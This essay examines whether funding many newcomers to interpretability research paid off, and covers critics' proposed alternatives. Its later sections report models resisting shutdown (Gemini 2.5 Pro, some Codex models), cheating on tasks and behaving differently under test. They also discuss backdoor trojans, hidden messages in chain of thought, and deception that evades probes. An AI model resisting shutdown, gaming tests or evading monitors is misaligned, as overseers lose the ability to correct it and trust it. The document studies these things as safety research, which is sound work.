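In his example, one grant of $1 million is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. Another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. On average both prevent 500, so he counted them as equally good. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he wrote for, was therefore willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if a success would be large enough. His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution,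 and Katharine McCormick, who paid for the early research on the contraceptive pill.

People remember the gambles that paid off, and Karnofsky admitted that he did not know how many had failed for each success. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post written in reply, proposed a study to find out. Nobody has counted the failures in the newcomers' interpretability research either.

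Karnofsky also gave advice on choosing risky projects. He wanted to back strong people with unusual ideas that few others appreciated, rather than "unremarkable people" with plans that happened to appeal to the funder. He looked for a recommendation from somebody who knew the subject deeply, and he was wary of anything already popular.

### Who applied it to independent researchers

Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, still takes this approach and says the people it funds include individual researchers with speculative ideas. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent AI safety researchers, adopted it too. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe the fund's general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager is very excited about it and the others are neutral. They thought such excitement "more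 likely to identify grants with the potential for significant impact" than a consensus in which nobody is thrilled. They explained the policy while discussing a grant for websites.

The fund had already backed one of the newcomers' best-known results. It paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and also supported Hoagy Cunningham, his co-author on sparse autoencoders. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, was not an expert in the field, but he thought the combined work of independent researchers and Anthropic on autoencoders represented "some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023".

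Karnofsky and the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund were defending risky grants to people they had chosen with some care. They did not argue that a funder should support a hundred ordinary beginners because a few would succeed. Testing that extension of their argument requires assumed numbers, because nobody knows the real success rate. The fund's managers made some rough estimates of value, including for independent researchers as a class, but guessed that they did so for only 5% to 20% of individual grants.

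### A hundred projects or twenty ideas

Suppose 100 newcomers each start a project with a 2% chance of a major result, and the projects succeed or fail independently. Then

chance of at least one major result = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

On average there will be two.

Now suppose that the 100 newcomers have only 20 different ideas, with five people working on each, and that an idea works either for all five or for none. They have 20 chances instead of 100:

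1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If five projects test each idea, the average number of successful projects is still 2, because an idea that works produces five successes at once. But those five successes amount to one discovery, so the average number of different discoveries falls from 2 to 0.4. An organiser who counted only successful projects would not notice the loss.

Both percentages also depend heavily on the assumed success rate:

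| Chance of success per idea | 100 different ideas | 20 different ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 10% |
| 2% | 87% | 33% |
| 5% | 99% | 64% |

Herding does less damage if a good idea often fails for one person but works for another. Suppose 4% of ideas are good, and anyone who tries a good one has an even chance of making it work. One person then has a 2% chance of a major result, as before. Five people with the same idea have a chance of 4% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 3.9%, and 20 such groups have a 55% chance of at least one major result. This is higher than the earlier 33%, but still well below the 87% for a hundred different ideas.

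Nobody has measured how many different ideas the newcomers had. Nanda's list of 200 problems could have led them to work on different things. But most people used the same few methods, and a flaw in a method affects every project that relies on it. In 2025, Nanda told beginners that learning to come up with good research ideas takes a very long time, and that they should "cheat" by choosing something well defined, such as an extension of a published paper. This is sensible for a learner, but if everyone follows this advice, their projects will cluster around the same papers.

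### What a hundred projects cost

A high chance of one success does not justify a programme that costs more than the success is worth. Smith received $40,000 for six months, and 100 projects at that price would cost $4 million. That is $2 million per expected discovery if the projects test 100 different ideas, and $10 million if they test only 20.

Mentors' time may be scarcer than money. If each project takes 30 hours of a mentor's time, 100 projects take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work by people who could be doing their own research. If 50 researchers each then spend half an hour reading about every project, that adds 2,500 hours.

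False findings are another drawback. If two of the 100 projects make a major discovery and 5% of the other 98 produce a convincing but false one, about five of the seven apparent discoveries will be wrong. Other researchers must then spend time finding out which, or build on the wrong ones. Nanda warns beginners that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false.

### Could funders have picked the winners?

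Karnofsky called hits "rare and probably hard to predict", and Smith's grant is a good example. Its stated purpose was to create language-model tools to help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content. A funder would not have expected a paper on sparse autoencoders from that plan. The glitch tokens also turned up during a project about something else.

Funders still selected among applicants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and accepted 37% of applications. One of its larger grants, according to Bergal, was $316,000 for MATS. In the following eleven months, the fund accepted only 19% of applications. These figures cover all the fund's subjects, not only interpretability, but they show that even a fund willing to take risks rejected most applications.

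Even a result that nobody could have predicted may be easy to recognise once it is half finished. The fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn research on steering, including the experiments on GPT-2 XL, into academic papers. Forum posts had already described the main findings by then, so the managers did not have to guess whether the idea would work.

This suggests a policy that takes less work than funding everyone for six months. Nanda advises newcomers who have learned the basics to work in sprints of one or two weeks, and to drop a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Suppose 100 people try an idea for two weeks, and a funder then supports the best ten for another 26 weeks. That takes 200 + 260 = 460 weeks of work, compared with 2,600 for supporting all 100 for 26 weeks. Even if the funder misses half of the major results, leaving one on average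 instead of two, each major result takes 460 weeks of work instead of 1,300.

Short trials favour ideas that show results quickly. Conjecture's first autoencoders gave unclear results on a language model, and an impatient funder might have ended the work then. A policy of short trials therefore needs some exceptions, and a knowledgeable manager's excitement could help in choosing them.

### Were the successful newcomers typical?

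Few of the people behind the best-known results were typical beginners. Nanda had already worked at Anthropic, and experienced researchers guided Panickssery, the refusal team and Cunningham's team. Rumbelow and Watkins are perhaps closest to the popular picture of outsiders who stumble on a discovery, but they too were in a selective programme.

This pattern may arise because good mentoring makes projects succeed, because programmes choose people who would have succeeded anyway, or because readers pay more attention to work with a familiar name on it. The available evidence cannot separate these explanations, but they have different consequences for a funder. If mentoring matters most, the supply of good mentors limits the number of discoveries, and paying for more unsupervised projects will add little. For example, if each unsupervised project had a 0.2% chance of producing a major result,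 100 of them would have only an 18% chance of producing at least one.

The successes are therefore weak evidence for funding beginners in general. They fit Karnofsky's original advice, to support strong people with unusual ideas, much better than they fit the extended argument. A defender can reply that nobody knows who the strong people are until they have tried some research. That is a good reason to give many people a first project, but the project can be short.

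### Would others have found the same things?

A discovery is worth less to a funder if somebody else was about to make it. Karnofsky warned that a grant that would also appeal to another funder may achieve little, because the money is "moving only a little more quickly" than the other funder's would. Funding research that a laboratory is already doing may achieve little for the same reason.

When Zhang circulated a draft of his comments on autoencoders, the main objection came from a senior figure in AI safety, whom he does not name. This person replied that Anthropic's work was much more valuable than the independent team's, which had appeared at about the same time, and that only Anthropic's gave enough evidence to be worth extending. Zhang and colleagues print the objection beside the original praise. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted that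 he lacked the expertise to judge.

A funder should not claim the whole value of a discovery that others were close to making. One of the Conjecture authors guessed that their report had saved Anthropic at most four months. If a method is useful for five years and others would have had it four months later, the outsiders contributed 4/60, or about 7%, of its value. This estimate leaves out the value of having a second team confirm the result.

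Steering vectors have the same problem, since academics were developing similar methods. The linear Othello board is harder to judge. Li's group had the network and the data and might soon have tried the labels "mine" and "yours", but Nanda tried them first. The glitch tokens may be the best example of a discovery that would otherwise have come much later, because nobody seems to have been looking for them. But with millions of people using ChatGPT, someone would probably have typed in one of the strings eventually.

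By spring 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund had decided to be stricter with applications for mechanistic interpretability. Other organisations were now funding and hiring in the field, partly because of advances by the fund's own grantees, and the fund's managers wanted to encourage other kinds of safety research. They called the change mild to moderate and remained broadly optimistic about the field. The change follows directly from Karnofsky's warning about popular areas. The case for funding another newcomer was weaker by 2024 than it had been in 2022.

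### Training as a separate return

A project that discovers nothing can still teach somebody to do research. The ARENA organiser made this point in reply to Segerie, saying that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork. At first the staff had not even pushed for topics related to safety.

The organiser added that some students' opinions of interpretability had risen during the course and others' had fallen, while their opinions of technical safety research had mostly improved. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If many students faced the same choice, the field brought new people into AI safety instead of taking them from more useful work. But this is one person's experience, and the organiser accepted that the course might have focused too much on interpretability.

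*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on a survey of alumni from the first four MATS cohorts. Of the 72 respondents, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Some of the quoted answers describe doctoral research that grew out of the programme. Another came from a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

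Only 46% of alumni responded, which implies a total of about 157. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. A later survey had 123 respondents, but according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, they were mostly engaged or successful alumni.

MATS reported less flattering results for the scholars who stayed for an extension after its 2024 programme. According to MATS, 75% of them published something, counting forum posts and code, and conferences accepted 57% of those publications. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 17% had no job by December 2024. Most had wanted to join a leading AI laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. A third were doing independent research and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, so the programme had partly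 trained more applicants for the same grants. The career percentages are consistent with a group of just 18 people, so they may not apply to other cohorts.

None of this shows what the training caused. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a MATS research manager who had also taught at ARENA, argues that the course mainly serves as a signal to other programmes. The research manager suspected that four people who entered prestigious fellowships after a two-week version of the course would have had a very good chance without it. One analysis of more than 600 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, found that 21.5% had done at least one other, so several programmes can claim the same person's success.

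A fair test would compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, because the two groups should be similar in ability. ARENA's staff replied that they had looked at such applicants and found that attendance made a difference, but they had not published the analysis. They also conceded that the difference could come from having ARENA on a CV. Participants in the two-week course rated its help in developing their technical skills at 9.15 out of 10 on average, though people are often generous about a course they have just finished.

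Even if the training worked, other research could have provided the same training. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie called the field a "honeypot" for technical people and wanted most of them to do other work. Much of what a beginner learns from an interpretability project, such as running experiments on a model and checking the results sceptically, would be just as useful for testing models for dangerous abilities. The MATS research manager's proposed course spends only one of its four research weeks on interpretability.

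The training doesn't have to be independent research either. When the Long-Term Future Fund paid for part of a master's degree at Stanford, its managers thought the student would be under less personal strain than an independent researcher, because universities usually offer more social support.

The training argument therefore supports paying beginners to do small research projects, but it gives only modest reasons to prefer interpretability, namely that it was cheap and that many people wanted to do it. It also favours different projects from those favoured by the argument about hits. Nanda recommends that beginners start with throwaway projects of one to five days and not worry about writing them up. These projects take up almost none of other researchers' reading time, but funding 100 of them does not provide 100 chances of a major discovery.

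## 2023 to 2026: what critics wanted studied instead

Whether the newcomers spent their time well depends partly on what else they could have done, and the critics disagreed about that. Casper wanted harder tests of interpretability tools. Segerie wanted most people to work on something else. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wanted researchers to study broad patterns of activity instead of circuits. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its earlier aims and told others in the field to consider doing the same.

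### Finding faults that somebody planted

Casper opened his series on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* and ended the series with a list of research he would rather see. He wanted to judge every tool by what an engineer could do with it. An explanation might let someone predict how a model will handle an unusual input, edit the model to change its behavior, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job. He also warned against choosing a difficult method over an easy one because the difficult one is more interesting.

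Trojans make such tests possible. A trojan is a fault that someone trains into a network and that stays hidden until a certain trigger appears. For example, an image classifier might label any photograph containing a small green star "bus" but label other photographs correctly. Casper thought that finding trojans was technically very similar to finding deception, since a deceptive model might also behave well until a rare situation arose. Under his programme, a junior researcher might have planted ten trojans in a network, given people a published interpretability tool, and counted how many they found. If they found six with the tool and five by looking through the network's mistakes instead, the tool helped them find one more trojan.

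He also recommended latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, which does not help if nobody can find the input that triggers the misbehavior. The latent version alters the model's activations directly. Suppose an activation is normally 2, and the unknown trigger raises it to 5. The trainer can set it to 5 without knowing the trigger, and train the model to behave well anyway. Segerie liked the idea too, but pointed out that it protects a model only against changes of the size the trainer allows. If the limit were 1, training would never raise the activation from 2 to 5. As far as he knew in 2023, nobody had tested the exact procedure.

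Other items on Casper's list were less suitable for beginners. He wanted networks that are interpretable by design and computers that propose the explanations people had been coming up with themselves. ACDC automated part of the second task a few months later.

### Readable reasoning, evaluations and governance

Segerie's list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* was much further from interpretability. It included the chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. He expected that the first AI systems able to plan something catastrophic would have to write down much of their reasoning in English, and that reading this text would be far easier than probing activations. He thought this about 60% likely, while the researcher who proposed the hypothesis gave it 20%.

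Segerie argued that developers should deliberately keep models' reasoning readable, and that researchers should check whether it gives the real causes of a model's answers and whether models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A beginner could have tested the first question by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but never mentions the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out the real cause. Segerie already knew of a 2023 paper that reported similar unfaithful explanations.

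Segerie also wanted benchmarks for dangerous abilities and tests for four warning signs of deception: pursuing goals, planning beyond the current task, understanding what the training is meant to achieve, and awareness of one's own situation. Other projects needed less machine learning, such as developing the workable definitions, audits and licensing rules that governments would need. He quoted Ngo's advice that a person with no background could write something new on such a topic within six months. He also thought that two producers of explanatory videos had plausibly reduced the risks from AI more than all interpretability research combined.

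Ngo objected that Segerie mostly asserted the value of these alternatives. He thought most research on coordination helps people now but does not teach them how to do better later. Segerie agreed that he had not yet argued the positive case. Another reader thought that so many junior researchers chose interpretability because it was almost the only thing they could do productively. That was an exaggeration, since a beginner could run the test with the hint on a public chat model. But many of the alternatives lacked the free software, tutorials and list of 200 problems that interpretability had.

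*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to critiques like Segerie's, points out that critics have to show interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the vast majority of futures, not just describe some in which it fails to make AI safer. Segerie's argument about priorities requires less, because a field can be useful and still have too many people in it. But he then has to show that the alternatives are better, which he left for later.

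### Studying the weather instead of the molecules

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott objected to explaining a network from its smallest parts. They noted that meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A modern model takes up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billionth as much. They argued that if such a short explanation captured everything important, one could probably have built a far smaller model. They added that a summary loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

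They preferred representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and use these patterns to control the model. Hendrycks, who had helped develop it, claimed it had made models forget dangerous knowledge, answer more honestly and resist attacks.

The argument about compression is a good objection to trying to explain a whole model in a page. It is a weaker objection to a short answer to a specific question. In the critics' own analogy, a weather forecast leaves out the molecules but may still be right about rain. The argument also applies to the critics' own proposal, since a direction for honesty is a very short summary too, and Tan and colleagues found many inputs on which steering vectors had the opposite of their intended effect.

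A junior researcher who followed this advice would have collected honest and dishonest answers, found a direction that separated them, and tested whether adding it changed the model's behaviour. Turner, Panickssery and the refusal team did something close to this in 2023 and 2024, and their work had links to the same training programme whose popularity worried critics. The newcomers were therefore already doing part of what the third alternative proposed.

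Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent". A few months later, Christopher Potts of Stanford gave counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One was that the discovery of induction heads had led to better state space models, which are rivals to the transformer. But Segerie had listed improved architectures among the harms of interpretability, because they make AI more powerful. So Potts's example shows that the field has been useful, but not that it has made AI safer.

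### Google DeepMind changes its strategy

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but by the end of 2025 it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Self-repair made experiments on single components hard to interpret, and the errors of sparse autoencoders persisted. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth explaining, such as cheating on tasks and noticing when they were being tested. The team now recommends roughly the following procedure.

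1. Choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI turn out well. An example is to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested.
2. Find a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models. Success should make the researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and linear probes.
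4. Develop a new method only if the simple ones fail, and compare it with them.

Researchers may also start from curiosity instead of a task. They should then pick a setting likely to be useful for several reasons, explore it for a fixed period, and afterwards look for a task that tests what they think they have learned. A researcher who has found no such task by the deadline may extend it once. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

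In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave a separate reason for each of the first two steps. Working on an objective task protects researchers from fooling themselves, and having a larger goal protects them from discovering true things that don't matter. A bad task can still mislead them. If every lie in a test comes with the written thought "I should lie now", a detector that only looks for such admissions will score perfectly but miss a careful liar who never writes them.

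The advice discourages much of the work newcomers had done. Google DeepMind does not consider toy models or very small language models such as GPT-2 small good places to explore, because researchers may study quirks that larger models do not share. It says such projects can be excellent but need a more convincing justification.

### Why does a reasoning model write "Wait"?

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project in MATS, supervised by the Google DeepMind team, shows how the procedure can work for newcomers. The team describes its account of the project as simplified. Venhoff and Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. The setting was promising because standard interpretability methods often fail on such models and few people had studied them.

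They began with a simple comparison. They took text that a reasoning model had written and checked, token by token, how differently the base model, from before the reasoning training, would have continued it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

divergence = sum of *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens,

where *p* is a token's probability in the reasoning model and *q* its probability in the base model. Suppose that at one point the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.60 and everything else 0.40, while the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

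0.60 · ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.95) ≈ 1.14.

At another point, the models give the likeliest token 0.91 and 0.90, and the divergence is only about 0.0006.

Most of the text was like the second case. Large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model writes "Wait" and goes back over an earlier step. When Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model continue from "Wait", it also went back over earlier steps fairly well. They guessed that the base model had already learned how to correct itself but not when.

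They chose a proxy task only after that. The task was to make the base model perform like the reasoning model with as little help as possible. In their hybrid, the base model wrote the text, the reasoning model only signalled when to go back, and a steering vector then made the base model go back. The hybrid closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models. For example, if the base model solved 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 65%, the hybrid would have closed 25 points of the 40-point gap.

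The task was a fair test of the idea, because the hybrid could have failed. A useful control would be to apply the same vector at random moments. If that worked equally well, the timing would not matter. The task's link to safety is looser. Google DeepMind thought the setting was important enough that the task only had to test the insight, so the rule that a project must serve a larger goal is not very strict for work on new models.

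In another MATS project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started instead with the goal of stopping a model from learning an unwanted lesson that was present in every training example, without changing the examples. After several methods failed, they removed, during training, the part of the activations that represented the unwanted concept. This could prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after learning a narrow bad habit.

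The two-week limit would have ended some good projects. Christina Lu's team, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised in MATS, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team explored without a clear goal for a month or two before finding a direction that seemed to represent the character. Google DeepMind admits that the project might have failed if the team had looked for tasks from the beginning, but replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it has more to discover by chance. Most beginners have neither, so the limit is better advice for them than for Lindsey.

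### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture may be misleading. He compared mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on a very different model.

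Gao argued that this kind of research does have objective tests. For instance, a researcher can write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text, and replace the model's real values with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. He conceded that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and nobody is keen to publish a result that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than the last one.

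Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with Redwood's circuit for names. That circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and does not explain the MLPs. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text, not over similar sentences, so the circuit gets less information from the rest of the model. But the team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas Redwood explained a model that already existed. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models. He also admits that randomly chosen parts of his models are much harder to interpret than the circuits his team selected, so the work does not yet pass Greenblatt's test of explaining parts picked at random.

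One reader doubted that the aim was coherent, because models contain more detail about the world than any person can know. The reader added that no one can be sure of the answer to even one question about a model without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. If Gao only wanted better evidence than other methods provide, the reader did not see why he called the work ambitious.

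Another reader gave a stronger reason to continue the research. Suppose a developer uses a probe to detect deception and trains the model until the probe stops responding. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead of training against the signal. The reader thought this might be possible after ten years of work with much help from AI, but did not claim that current methods could do it.

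In a comment under Google DeepMind's announcement, Ngo again defended curiosity, as he had in 2023. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of theories they had not yet thought of. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. In the announcement, the team accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research, and that part of the field should do it. The team claims only that researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it. It also finds it hard to tell how many people are attempting full reverse-engineering, so its claim about the balance of the field rests largely on impressions. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also defends open-ended research, with a story about Venetian glassmaking.

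*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) made a more specific objection. It argues that research on internals can aim to understand a model or to change a score, and that judging it by scores will gradually drive out work aimed at understanding. Suppose one team spends three months studying a model's activations, raises a safety score from 60 to 70, and learns how the behaviour arises. Another team raises it to 72 in an afternoon with a better prompt. Anyone who looks only at the score will stop funding the first team. The essay cites a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers warned that the descriptions might include things the activations do not contain. Such a tool could improve a score without giving anyone an explanation they can trust.

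Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this objection. It says a proxy task can test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. It also asks for strict comparisons with simpler methods mainly when a project claims to have a better method. The objection is therefore unfair to the strategy as written, but the danger it describes is real when the strategy is applied, because scores are much easier to compare than explanations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the camps. It credits the pragmatic side with seeing that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something.

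### How the alternatives have fared

The benchmarks Casper wanted have been among the most useful research of the period, largely because the results were disappointing. Prompting beat steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on AxBench, and ordinary probes did at least as well as autoencoder probes across 113 tasks. Google DeepMind says it learned far more from practical tasks than from the months it spent making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. These comparisons needed no new theory, and researchers could have run smaller versions in 2023.

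Competitions to find hidden faults have given mixed results. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained much of both networks in Casper's challenge. In Anthropic's later contest, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Google DeepMind calls this great work but a far from perfect imitation of the real problem, because a clever search could find some obviously suspicious documents in the training data. Even a good detection rate may be too low for safety. Segerie considered a 2019 method limited even though it found about 90% of trojans.

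Reading the chain of thought has had at least one clear success. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seemed to resist being shut down, but Google DeepMind's researchers used its chain of thought to work out that it was only confused by its instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain the resistance in every model.

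The method's weakness is that a model need not write down what matters, an objection Evan Hubinger made to Segerie in 2023. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) still warns that written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside a model, and calls for mechanistic checks. This warning does not refute Segerie, who had wanted researchers to check whether the reasoning is honest. But it does mean a safety plan should not depend on this method alone, and it strengthens the case for studying internals as a second source of evidence.

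Hubinger also predicted that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a steering vector exposed behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, is some evidence that he was right. Segerie had presented evaluations as an alternative to interpretability, but this evaluation depended on it.

Governance and public outreach are the hardest to judge, because nobody can compare the same year with and without a newsletter or a legal definition. Segerie may have been right that such work mattered more than interpretability, but no measurement supports his claim about the two video producers. It would be unfair to require circuits to beat a baseline and then accept this claim on intuition.

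### What a beginner could have done in 2023

Some of the advice depends on models that did not exist when the newcomers chose their projects. Models trained to reason at length only became available late in 2024. According to Google DeepMind, people had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen little more than models remarking that a question looked like a test. The table gives a possible first project under each proposal.

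| Proposal | Possible first project | Feasible with models of 2022–24? |
|---|---|---|
| Casper: planted faults | Plant trojans in an image classifier and count how many a tool helps people find | Yes |
| Segerie: readable reasoning | Add a misleading hint and see whether the model's reasoning mentions it | Yes, but not with reasoning models until late 2024 |
| Segerie: evaluations and governance | Write a test for one dangerous ability, or a definition that a law could use | Yes |
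| Hendrycks and Hiscott: representations | Find a direction for honesty and test it on new questions | Yes, and newcomers did similar work |
| Google DeepMind: proxy tasks | Find out why a deployed model disobeys an instruction | Only for simpler behaviours |
| Gao: full understanding | Explain one behaviour of a small model and test the explanation strictly | Yes, but with more complicated circuits |

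It would be unfair to blame the newcomers for not studying evaluation awareness or long chains of reasoning in 2023. Google DeepMind itself says that where good proxy tasks do not yet exist, it is usually best to wait until models improve. Their work on toy models is partly excusable too, because someone learning the methods in 2022 had few realistic behaviours to practise on.

The advice to try simple methods first was different, because Casper gave it in February 2023, it needed no new models, and a beginner could follow it in a few days by training a linear probe or writing a better prompt. If a hundred beginners had each tested one published claim against such a baseline, they would probably have found some of the weaknesses of autoencoders and steering vectors a year or more earlier. But someone would have had to suggest those projects, and the lists and courses the beginners learned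 from mostly contained projects about finding new circuits. The people who taught the newcomers were therefore at least as responsible for the missed opportunity as the newcomers themselves.
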